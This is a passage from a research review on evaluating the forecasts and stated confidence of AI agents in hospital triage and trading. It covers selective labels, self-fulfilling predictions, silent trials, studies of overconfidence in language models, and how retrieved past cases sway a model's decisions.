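Some outcomes go unobserved because of the decision itself. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with bail. A court learns whether a defendant would skip the hearing only if the judge releases them. Similarly, a hospital learns how a patient fares at home only if it sends the patient home.

Suppose staff sent home 700 of 1,000 patients and admitted 300. An agent run later on the same records would have sent home 650 of those 700 and 100 of the 300, or 750 in total. Of the 650, 13 became seriously ill at home. Nobody knows how the other 100 would have done there. The agent's failure rate could be anywhere from 1.7% (13 of 750), if all 100 had stayed well, to 15.1% (113 of 750), if all had become seriously ill.

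The 100 might have done worse than the 650, of whom 2% became ill, because staff may have admitted them for unrecorded reasons, such as looking grey or being barely able to stand. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same asymmetry in lending, where repayment records show whether a model was right to be stricter than the loan officers, but not whether it was right to be more lenient. In an emergency department, the evidence is therefore weakest for the patients whom an overconfident agent would wrongly send home.

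Selective testing causes a related problem. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) discusses models that look for structural heart disease in an electrocardiogram, a cheap and common test. Only patients who also had an expensive heart scan have a confirmed diagnosis. If a model flags 80% of people with the disease and 20% of those without it, 73% of its flags are right in a scanned group where 40% have the disease. Among all patients with an electrocardiogram, of whom perhaps 5% have the disease, only 17% of its flags are right. A confidence of 73% in each flag would be well calibrated in the first group and overconfident by 56 percentage points in the second.

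### When a warning prevents the harm

*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that many prediction methods mistakenly assume that past decisions did not affect the recorded outcomes. That assumption can make a good forecaster look overconfident.

Suppose an agent's probabilities are exactly right for patients who get no early treatment. It gives 100 patients a 40% chance of deteriorating and another 400 a 5% chance. Without early treatment, 40 of the first group and 20 of the second would deteriorate. But doctors respond to the warnings by treating the 100 high-risk patients at once, which cuts their risk to 10%. Ten of them deteriorate, along with 20 of the others.

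| | No early treatment | High-risk patients treated early |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 60 | 30 |
| Observed rate after a 40% forecast | 40% | 10% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.06 |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Brier score | 0.086 | 0.074 |
| Skill score against the base rate | 0.19 | −0.31 |

The forecasts are the same in both columns. The warnings halved the number of patients who deteriorated, yet the agent now looks 30 points overconfident about the high-risk group and scores worse than a forecaster who always predicts the base rate. Its raw Brier score improves only because deterioration has become rarer. If an engineer recalibrated the 40% forecasts to 10%, doctors might stop treating those patients early, and 40 of every 100 would again deteriorate.

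Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017), in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, simulated how treatment affects the validation of a risk model that was correct for untreated patients. When half the patients, mostly those at higher risk, received a treatment that halved their odds of the outcome, only 76% of the predicted number of events occurred. When three-quarters of patients received a stronger treatment, 49% of the predicted number occurred.

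Whether the agent made an error depends on what it was asked. The right answer was 40% if the question was how likely the patient was to deteriorate without early treatment, and 10% if it was about the risk under usual care, which here includes early treatment. A prompt that asks only for the risk of deterioration leaves the agent to guess which is meant, so the evaluator should specify the treatment as well as the time limit.

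### Forecasts that fulfil themselves

A forecast can also bring about the event it predicts. If an agent forecasts a 90% chance that a patient will be admitted, and doctors admit the patient because of that forecast, an evaluator who uses admission as the outcome will count the agent's influence as accuracy.

The consequences are worse when a pessimistic forecast leads doctors to withhold care. Suppose 100 patients each have a 50% chance of surviving with intensive care and a 10% chance without it. An agent that predicts a 10% chance even with intensive care is badly wrong. But if doctors believe it and give the beds to other people, about ten of the patients survive and the agent looks well calibrated.

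Discrimination can hide the harm too. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses predicted survival to choose which cancer patients get radiotherapy. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them, although they are the ones who benefit. To add illustrative numbers, suppose both tumour types are equally common and that, with treatment, 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours and 60% of those with slow-growing tumours survive six months. If stopping treatment cuts the 40% to 20%, the model separates survivors from non-survivors more clearly, and its AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

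A rise or fall in AUROC therefore doesn't show whether an agent is helping. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also analyze calibration in a simple setting where doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. They prove that if a model that ignores treatment is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed any treatment that mattered.

### Ways to recover the missing outcome

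In a silent trial, the agent makes forecasts for real patients as they arrive, but clinicians don't see them, so the forecasts can't influence care. Such a trial can also expose problems that don't show up in old records. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model that detects blocked kidneys in infants, and its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the image format had changed. After the team dealt with these differences, the AUROC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91.

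A silent trial removes the agent's influence, but staff still choose whom to treat and whom to send home, so the trial only tests forecasts of what happens under usual care. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a review that found huge differences in how researchers run these trials and a lack of clear guidelines.

Random assignment can show what happens under the other decision. A hospital might randomly choose whether to send home or observe patients about whom experienced doctors disagree, though it could not ethically do this for an obvious heart attack. Pajouheshnia and colleagues found that when treatment is random, evaluators can score a forecast of untreated risk on the untreated patients alone, though this leaves a smaller sample. The results apply only to the kinds of patients who took part, so a trial of borderline cases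 provides little evidence about clear ones.

Another option is to randomise whether staff see the agent's advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) shows how to learn from such a trial even though many outcomes remain hidden. Suppose each arm has 1,000 patients. Without the advice, staff admit 300, and 20 of those sent home become seriously ill. With it, they admit 310, and 12 of those sent home become seriously ill. Randomisation gives both arms about the same number of patients who would become seriously ill if sent home, so the advice must have led staff to admit about eight more of them. About two of the ten extra admissions were therefore unnecessary.

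This calculation assumes that one patient's admission doesn't affect another's outcome, which is doubtful when beds are short. It also measures how staff perform with the agent's advice, not how the agent would perform alone. D'Amour explains that the trial can only put bounds on the latter, because when staff keep a patient the agent would have sent home, nobody sees what would have happened if the patient had gone home. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising by caregiver instead of by patient. That seems sensible for triage, since a nurse who has seen the agent's advice on one patient may apply the lesson to the next.

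Evaluators need to follow up patients who go home. Wong and Wong counted return visits within 72 hours that led to admission, and deaths within seven days. But a patient may return to a different hospital, so an evaluator who assumes that everyone without a recorded return stayed well will make confident discharges look safer than they were. Wong and Wong also had no outcome for ten patients who left before anyone saw them. Some of them may have left because a low triage level gave them a long wait.

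Reweighting uses existing records to estimate what would have happened without treatment. If doctors treat 80% of patients with a certain profile, each untreated patient with that profile counts as five, so that the untreated group resembles the whole population. This works only if the records contain everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, and if some patients of every kind went untreated. In Pajouheshnia and colleagues' simulations, reweighting corrected the ratio of observed to predicted events from 0.76 to 1.00 when both conditions held. When treatment depended on a strong risk factor missing from the records, the ratio was 0.38, so reweighting made a sound model look even more overconfident.

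In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn that standard corrections often fail even when the records are complete. For example, if doctors admit every patient with a certain kind of chest pain, none are sent home, so there is nobody to reweight. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using the experts' decision as the label where experts consistently agree. That is reasonable when the experts are right, but it again rewards an agent for sharing their mistakes. Without such labels, an evaluator may have to report a range, as in the example of 1.7% to 15.1%.

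### Why a price can be ambiguous

Although a price alone doesn't show whether the agent was right, using prices as outcomes avoids some of these problems. Anyone can look up a closing price, and a small trade barely affects it. The price is also available whether or not the agent traded, so an evaluator can score forecasts for trades that the agent declined.

A share bought at 100 might fall to 97 the next day and reach 104 after ten trading days. An agent that predicted a rise would be wrong after one day but right after ten. If it had a rule to sell after a 3% loss, it would lose money even though its ten-day forecast was correct. Unless the agent states in advance what period its forecast covers, a generous evaluator can often find a date on which it was right. The natural choice is the period for which the agent plans to hold the share.

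Trading costs can make a well-calibrated forecast unprofitable. Suppose an agent predicts whether a price will rise or fall by 0.5%, states 55% confidence each time, and is right 55% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated and earns an average of 0.05% per trade before costs. If buying and selling together cost 0.1%, it gains 0.4% on each win and loses 0.6% on each loss, for an average loss of 0.05% per trade.

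Overlapping trades make it hard to match results to judgments. If an agent buys on Monday, buys more on Wednesday and sells half on Friday, the account may show a single profit for three decisions. Scoring each forecast against the price at the end of the period it covers solves that problem, although forecasts for overlapping periods are still not independent.

An agent that trades in large amounts also has to account for its own effect on the price. If its purchases push a thinly traded share from 100 to 102, its own orders have made its forecast of a rise come true. The gain may disappear when it sells, because selling pushes the price back down. A test on historical prices can't show this, since those prices don't respond to the agent's orders. Other traders can also reduce the gain by copying the agent and driving up the price before it has finished buying. For a large position, the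 outcome should therefore be calculated from the prices the agent paid and received for the whole holding, after costs.

### From doubtful outcomes to stored facts

A case store can preserve all these errors while leaving out the details that would reveal them. The stored case for one of the high-risk patients whom doctors treated early might list the vital signs and "stable after 24 hours" but omit the treatment. When a similar patient arrives, the agent retrieves that case, which looks like evidence that such patients can safely wait.

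Retrieving more cases doesn't help if they all have the same flaw. "Ten similar patients went home and none returned" covers only patients whom staff thought well enough to leave, and it may miss those who later went to a different hospital. A trading record of "long, +2%" may describe a profit before costs, over a different time horizon, or one that the agent's own order created. The agent's decisions also affect which cases are added to the store. If it marks every patient with a certain pattern as urgent, the store never gains a case in which such a patient waited.

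Wong and Wong's store contains no outcomes, so an agent can't find a treated patient's recovery there and take it as proof of low risk. A store with outcomes should record the treatment, when someone checked the result and how they decided it. For a trade, it should record the horizon, the costs and the prices the agent paid and received. Unknown results need their own label, like the one Ay and colleagues gave their 15 unclassified patients, because an agent will count them as successes if they are filed under "no harm".

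## How overconfident are current models, and what makes them so?

Researchers mostly measure overconfidence on tasks with fixed answers, where the model's prediction can't change the outcome. Most current models are overconfident on these tasks, but the gap between confidence and accuracy ranges from almost nothing to more than 50 percentage points, and some models are underconfident.

### The average gap

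Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, after registering their analysis plan. On average, the models gave their preferred answers an 88% chance of being right, but 79% of those answers were right.

That nine-point gap averages over easy and hard questions. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where they got only 58.6% right. On science trivia and school reading tests, where they did well, all but the smallest model were underconfident. The LifeEval task showed the same pattern with a single kind of question. The models greatly overestimated their chance of guessing an age at death to within one year, but they underestimated their chance of guessing it to within 20 years, giving an average probability of 80.5% when the correct figure was 92.0%.

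Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. Suppose a model gets 50% right on a hard test, 80% on a medium one and 95% on an easy one, but its average confidence is 65%, 80% and 87.5%. It is overconfident by 15 points on the hard test and underconfident by 7.5 points on the easy one. A researcher who adds more hard questions will report a larger gap, although the model hasn't changed. A hospital therefore can't correct an agent by subtracting nine points from every confidence level it states.

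Newer models still show large gaps between confidence and accuracy on difficult work. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models from six companies on 41 questions about a synthetic set of investment documents, running each question three times. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of 98.5% but was right 82.9% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged about 92% confidence and was right 89% of the time. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their wording, so the true gaps are probably smaller.

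The gap was much wider when a model predicted which unsolved problems it could solve. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the statement was flawed. The model gave itself an average chance of 61.7% on the remaining 87 and solved nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas predicting 10.3% for every conjecture would have scored 0.093.

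The way the model chose the problems probably widened that gap, because a list restricted to problems it rated at 50% or more will contain many that it overrated and few that it underrated. A trading agent that trades only when its confidence passes a threshold selects its cases in the same way, so its trades may show more overconfidence than its forecasts as a whole. The conjecture ratings were still useful for ranking, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70.

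Models also give ranges that are too narrow. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models to estimate population statistics, such as the share of a country's adults with diabetes, and to give a range for each that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. The models' estimates of percentages from a US health survey were also far too low, with a median of 18% compared with a true median of 40.3%.

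### Agents that predict their own success

An agent's success is harder to predict than the correctness of a single answer, because its task can fail at any of many steps. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. The tasks typically require changes to several files, and a solution succeeds if it passes hidden tests. A separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before, during or after the work. This agent could read the files but not run the code.

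| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a search for faults | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for faults | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

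In estimates made after attempting the tasks, the three agents overstated their success rates by 38, 55 and 34 percentage points. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36. Using each model's actual success rate as the estimate for every task would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all the methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, but only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

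Estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than reviews of the finished code, even though the reviewer had more information. The difference was not statistically significant for any model. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the 95% interval was 0.50 to 0.75 for the estimates and 0.46 to 0.70 for the reviews. One hundred tasks are enough to show overconfidence of this size, but too few to establish that early estimates rank tasks better than later reviews.

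Confidence usually fell during a task. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success was 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. But the drop was about as large on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. A supervisor who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would therefore have stopped tasks that were going to succeed as well as tasks that were going to fail.

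### Does asking for faults add information?

Kaddour and colleagues also told some reviewers to search for bugs before giving an estimate. This reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. When most attempts fail, though, lowering every estimate will improve calibration, even if the search reveals nothing about the code.

To test whether searching for bugs added information or just lowered the estimates, the researchers compared how far the estimates fell for working and broken code. GPT's fell by 11 points when the code worked and 12 when it didn't, so the search only lowered them. Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits a curve from stated probabilities to outcomes, brought GPT's ECE down to 0.01 without any search for bugs. Since GPT's AUROC was only 0.58, that correction must have moved most estimates close to the base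 rate.

Looking for faults seemed to add some information for the other two models. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for faulty code and 5 for working code, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. The difference between faulty and working code was not statistically significant for either model (p = 0.18 and 0.09), so this needs a larger test. In one case, a one-line fix failed after an ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer that looked for faults had noticed that a later step would drop the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

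The same comparison would work for a triage agent. If prompting the agent to look for reasons to doubt a "can wait" decision lowers its confidence equally for patients who stay well and patients who deteriorate, the prompt hasn't helped tell the two groups apart.

### Models that are not confident enough

Some recent models are underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, found that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

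Given the same prompt and questions, one model can be overconfident and another underconfident. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) tested four models on medical exam questions, hospital records and questions that take several steps to answer. Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident on all three, while Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K2.6 were underconfident on all three. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, was overconfident on the exam questions and underconfident on the rest. An instruction to be less confident would have improved Qwen3.5-9B's calibration and worsened Kimi K2.6's.

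Calibration also depends on how well a model knows the subject. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) asked GPT-5.4, before it answered trivia questions, how likely it was to get them right. The model's ECE was 0.195 in English and 0.205 after the questions were translated into Marathi, an Indian language. On questions about local events from Marathi news sources, it was 0.421. Those questions also differed from the trivia in other ways, but the result suggests that good calibration on a public exam may not carry over to one hospital's patients.

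Sometimes stated confidence depends mostly on which model is answering. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six frontier models could judge a writer's age. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the judgment was wrong. Average confidence differed widely and consistently from model to model. Anyone who picks the most confident of several agents may therefore just be picking the model that tends to report high confidence.

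### Training on people's preferences

One proposed cause of overconfidence is the training that turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, and then often on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the assistant learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who compare answers often prefer confident ones to hedged ones. If so, an assistant can raise its score by sounding more confident, even if it isn't right more often.

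GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards preferred answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found the same pattern in six newer open models by comparing each base model with its assistant version on a general knowledge test. The assistant versions were about five points more accurate, but the average expected calibration error (ECE) of their token probabilities was 0.22, up from 0.06 for the base models. Most of that increase remained without the chat format, so the training was mainly responsible.

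This comparison doesn't show which part of the training caused the overconfidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* describes work by Xie and colleagues (2026) that separates the parts. Models that learned by imitating example answers tended towards good calibration, while models that learned by maximising a reward became overconfident. This fits the preference explanation, but some of the same reward methods can also reward correct answers, so human preferences may not be the only cause.

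Preference training can't fully explain overconfidence, because base models were also poorly calibrated when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked them to state their confidence as a percentage. On a test that asked about wrong answer options as well as right ones, their average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.39, compared with 0.61 for the assistants. Assistant training also doesn't always lead to overconfidence, since Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 are assistants and weren't overconfident.

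### Grading that rewards guesses

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right averages 0.2 points by guessing and none by declining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that under this rule declining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

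They suggest adding a penalty for wrong answers and stating it in the question. If the model should answer only when its chance of being right, p, is above a threshold t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 90%, the penalty is nine points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 and should decline, while one that is 95% sure expects 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 and should answer.

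OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. A leaderboard based on accuracy ranks the older model higher. If the test added one point for each right answer and subtracted one for each wrong answer, the older model would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer one −4.

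The arithmetic is sound, but it explains why models commit to answers better than why they state high confidence. A model that labels its guesses "20%" is well calibrated if about 20% of them are right. Grading by accuracy ignores that percentage, so inflating it neither raises nor lowers the model's score. A guess misleads when it comes without a percentage and the reader takes it as certain. Kalai and colleagues also rely on theory and a review of benchmarks rather than a direct test, which would train two copies of one model under different grading rules and compare their confidence.

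A triage agent usually has to choose a level, so it may not be able to answer "I don't know." If developers reward it only for matching the correct level, it has no incentive to report that the choice between levels 2 and 3 was close.

### Defending a finished answer

A model may also become more confident in an answer because it has already given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as their own earlier reply or as something the user had written. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher, depending on the measure, when the answer appeared to be the model's own. An older experiment with GPT-4o, reported in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, suggests the same effect. On expert-level physics questions, the ECE was 0.43 when the model answered and stated its confidence together, and 0.21 when it only estimated how many of ten questions it could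 get right.

Kaddour and colleagues' results suggest that this effect explains little of the overconfidence in agents. GPT and Claude were about as overconfident before starting the work as after it, and Gemini was more overconfident before, when the models had no work to defend. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, both GPT and Gemini were more confident in GPT's code. GPT's confidence averaged 74% for its own code and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's averaged 72% for its own code and 91% for GPT's. These ratings may partly reflect real quality, since GPT solved more of the full set of tasks.

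Models can also judge their confidence more accurately after they answer. Kale asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after answering. On mathematics, Claude's AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.50 to 0.79. On logic puzzles, GPT's calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.48 to 0.29, but Claude's rose from 0.34 to 0.47. When the models invented facts, their average confidence was 84% before answering and 76% afterwards, so most of the false certainty existed before they answered.

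The two studies may differ because a model can check a short calculation more easily than code. A mistake in a short calculation is often visible on the page, but code can look plausible and fail only when someone runs it. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' examples, an agent gave a task a 45% chance of success because it wasn't sure of the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing tidy code that used a setting, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the code failed. A triage note is more like code, since a coherent explanation for sending a patient to the waiting room doesn't show whether the patient is safe there.

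### Long contexts

Agents often work with long records, where the relevant fact may be hard to find. Sánchez repeated the investment questions with the relevant documents buried in a full folder. Accuracy fell by 4 to 18 points across all six models. GPT-5.6-sol's confidence barely changed, so its overconfidence grew from about 16 points to 19. Fable 5's overconfidence grew from about 2 points to 8, counting only answers that stated a confidence.

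This may just be the hard-easy effect again, because burying the evidence made the task harder and confidence didn't fall enough to match. The full folder also made the agents search more. On more than half the questions, Fable 5 used up its search allowance and had to answer. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a long text from that of a difficult search. Kaddour and colleagues' agents became less confident as their record of the work grew, which is evidence against the idea that more text always raises confidence.

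The content of the added text probably matters more than its length. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the text before a fixed answer greatly changed that answer's token probability. Adding retrieved cases, for example, can make an agent more confident without making it right more often.

### Does longer reasoning make it worse?

Many models can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose the amount of reasoning. Studies have produced conflicting results on how this reasoning affects the models' confidence.

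Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Larger reasoning budgets consistently made calibration worse. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that expected calibration error (ECE) rose by seven points for o3-mini between its low and high reasoning settings, but by only two points for Claude. Its analysis included questions that the models got wrong at every setting, so any rise in confidence on those questions counted as harm.

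*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes a mechanism by which longer reasoning could make a model more confident without making it more accurate. Suppose a model settles on an answer at the start and its later reasoning builds on that choice. Each new sentence is then more likely to support the answer than to challenge it. If the model bases its confidence on how coherent its reasoning is, its confidence will rise as the reasoning gets longer, even though its answer hasn't changed. For example, a triage agent that begins with "probably indigestion" could keep adding reasons for that diagnosis and grow more confident in it. But the argument assumes that the model never changes its first answer. If the model finds and corrects a mistake while reasoning, longer reasoning can improve accuracy too.

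*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that longer reasoning helped when models had to find as many correct solutions to a problem as they could. With short reasoning, models stayed highly confident even as they missed more solutions. With longer reasoning, they found more solutions, and their confidence fell as the problems became harder. This makes sense because a model that keeps looking and finds another solution has direct evidence that its first list was incomplete.

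Reasoning models also did better in Michael and colleagues' results. On LifeEval, the correlation between stated confidence and the true chance of success averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. The reasoning models gave an average probability of 53.5% and had a true success rate of 54.2%, while the others gave 66.5% and had a rate of 52.8%. However, the models also differed in their training, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when one model reasons for longer.

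Hobor and colleagues varied the reasoning effort within nine models and found no consistent effect on accuracy or on how often the models' ranges contained the true value. More effort widened the ranges relative to the estimates, but not by enough to help. The choice of model mattered much more. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with only 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

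These results are easier to reconcile if the effect depends on whether reasoning can supply what the model lacks. More reasoning can expose a calculation error or suggest a diagnosis the agent hadn't considered, but it can't supply a pending blood result or tomorrow's news about a company. An agent that lacks such a fact shouldn't become more confident just because it has produced a longer explanation. In Lacombe and colleagues' study, models that could search for evidence reached 89.3% accuracy, compared with 48.7% for reasoning alone. But in a small trial by Hobor and colleagues, searching made two of the more accurate models worse.

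## What do retrieved cases do to a decision and to the confidence behind it?

Retrieving past cases can sometimes supply a fact that an agent lacks, which longer reasoning can't do. A triage agent can look up how nurses handled similar patients, and a trading agent can look up how similar bets turned out. If the cases are relevant and accurate, the agent should be right more often, and its confidence should rise to match. The danger is amplified confidence, a rise in confidence without a matching rise in correct results. Retrieved cases can cause it in several ways, some of which have been studied much more closely than others.

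### Copying the recorded decision

A retrieved case consists of its facts and the decision recorded for it. To find out which part influences a model, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, changed one part at a time. They paraphrased nine public policies, including Airbnb's refund rules and Apple's warranty, and wrote 310 requests. They kept 65 close calls, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved in one, two or three of four trial decisions. For each request they wrote near-copies, changing a few facts so that the rules called for approval or for denial. They gave the model three near-copies before it decided the request. In different runs, all three were labeled APPROVE, all three were labeled DENY, or none was labeled.

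In one request, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rental ran out after ten minutes. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved the refund in three of six decisions. DeepSeek then received three weaker complaints as past cases, including one from guests who had left the hot tap running for an hour. It approved the refund in none of six decisions when those complaints were labeled DENY, and every time when they were labeled APPROVE.

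Across all 65 requests, changing the labels from DENY to APPROVE raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. The table shows this label effect for seven models, and the effect of replacing unlabeled near-copies that call for denial with unlabeled ones that call for approval. Each column gives results for two sets of near-copies. The correct decision for near-copies in the first set often depended on a different rule from the request. The second set changed only the facts that made the request a close call.

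| Model | Label effect (first set, second set) | Facts effect (first set, second set) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1, +51.9 | −23.8, −12.1* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2, +31.3 | −22.1, −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0, +23.1 | −27.2, −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4*, −3.6* | −19.0, −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3, +36.4 | −19.5, −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8*, +2.3* | −12.8, −25.1 |
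| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1*, −7.9 | −27.2, −41.0 |

*Changes in approval rate, in percentage points. An asterisk means that the 95% interval includes zero.*

Yao and colleagues detected no positive label effect in the largest Claude and GPT models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. But larger shifts on individual requests can cancel out in the average. In the second set, APPROVE labels made Opus more likely to approve 11 requests and less likely to approve 20.

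Telling DeepSeek to disregard the labels only partly worked. The label effect was 39.0 points in a fresh run, 29.1 with an instruction not to rely on recorded decisions, and 21.8 with a warning that past decisions might be wrong. Written reasoning also reduced the effect, from 55.1 points to 37.5 on a separate set of fictional policies.

Labels had the most effect when the past cases closely resembled the request. When DeepSeek was given near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the label effect fell from 39.6 points to 6.3, too small to detect. This is a problem for case stores, because retrieval programs look for the closest matches. The researchers also put all 780 near-copies in a store and had a keyword search choose three for each request. Reversing every label in the store moved DeepSeek's approval rate 24.9 points towards the reversed labels. The shift was 15.6 points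 when the store held no near-copies of the request itself. They detected no such shift in Opus or Sol.

A triage agent that behaves like DeepSeek would be most likely to repeat a nurse's old mistake when the new patient closely resembles the one the nurse misjudged.

### Contrast with the retrieved facts

Past cases still affect decisions when their recorded outcomes are removed. DeepSeek approved 58.5% of requests when it saw unlabelled cases that deserved denial, but only 34.6% when the unlabelled cases deserved approval. The facts of the cases therefore had the opposite effect from the labels. All six Claude and GPT models showed the same pattern, with effects of 13 to 41 points. In the hot-water example, DeepSeek always approved the refund when the unlabelled past cases were weak complaints. It never approved it when they involved cancelled stays or no water at all, and it called ten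 minutes of hot water a minor inconvenience.

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. Strong cases may make the model stricter about approving requests, which would be a bias. Or the model may infer from them what the new request lacks, which could be sensible if the missing feature matters under the rules. Their results don't settle which is right. DeepSeek's facts effect was about 25 points whether human judges favoured approving the request or denying it. In triage, either process could make a patient with moderate chest pain look well when the retrieved cases are three patients in shock.

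Even correctly labelled cases can make decisions worse. Three annotators judged 40 of the requests using only the written policy. Retrieving correctly labelled cases lowered Opus's agreement with the annotators by 19.7 points and Sol's by 15.4. However, the policies did not directly settle 35 of the 40 requests, so the annotators' answers to those were judgments on close calls.

The experiment measured decisions, not confidence, and used no medical or trading cases. The researchers also wrote the past cases themselves and chose requests that DeepSeek found difficult, so the effects may be smaller with real records and clearer requests. But the results raise a concern about one common measure of confidence, how often a model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. By that measure, DeepSeek was evenly split on the hot-water refund without past cases and completely certain with them, though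 which answer it gave depended only on how those cases were labeled.

### Counting one episode several times

Suppose a triage agent starts with even odds that a patient has a serious infection. It retrieves three past cases, each of which favours infection by 3 to 1. In other words, the agent would be three times as likely to find such a case if the patient has the infection as if not. If the cases are independent, their odds multiply:

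3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or 27/28 = 96%.

But if all three records describe one earlier patient who came back twice in the same week, they are only one piece of evidence. The odds are then 3 to 1, which justifies only 75% confidence. An agent that counts the episode three times is overconfident by 21 percentage points.

Many real cases fall between these extremes. As a rough guide, we can divide the number of cases by Kish's design effect. With a correlation of 0.5, three cases count as 1.5 independent ones, which would justify about 84% confidence in the example.

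A trading agent like META, which retrieves up to five past trades by comparing recent prices, could easily make this mistake. Recent prices look much the same from one day to the next, so its five closest matches may all come from one rally. In that case, together they are evidence of only one success.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) measured how models handle such evidence. Each of its 2,976 puzzles had a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that each made three reports about it. Every report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt gave all the probabilities, including how much reports from the same source depended on each other, so the researchers could calculate the correct answer exactly.

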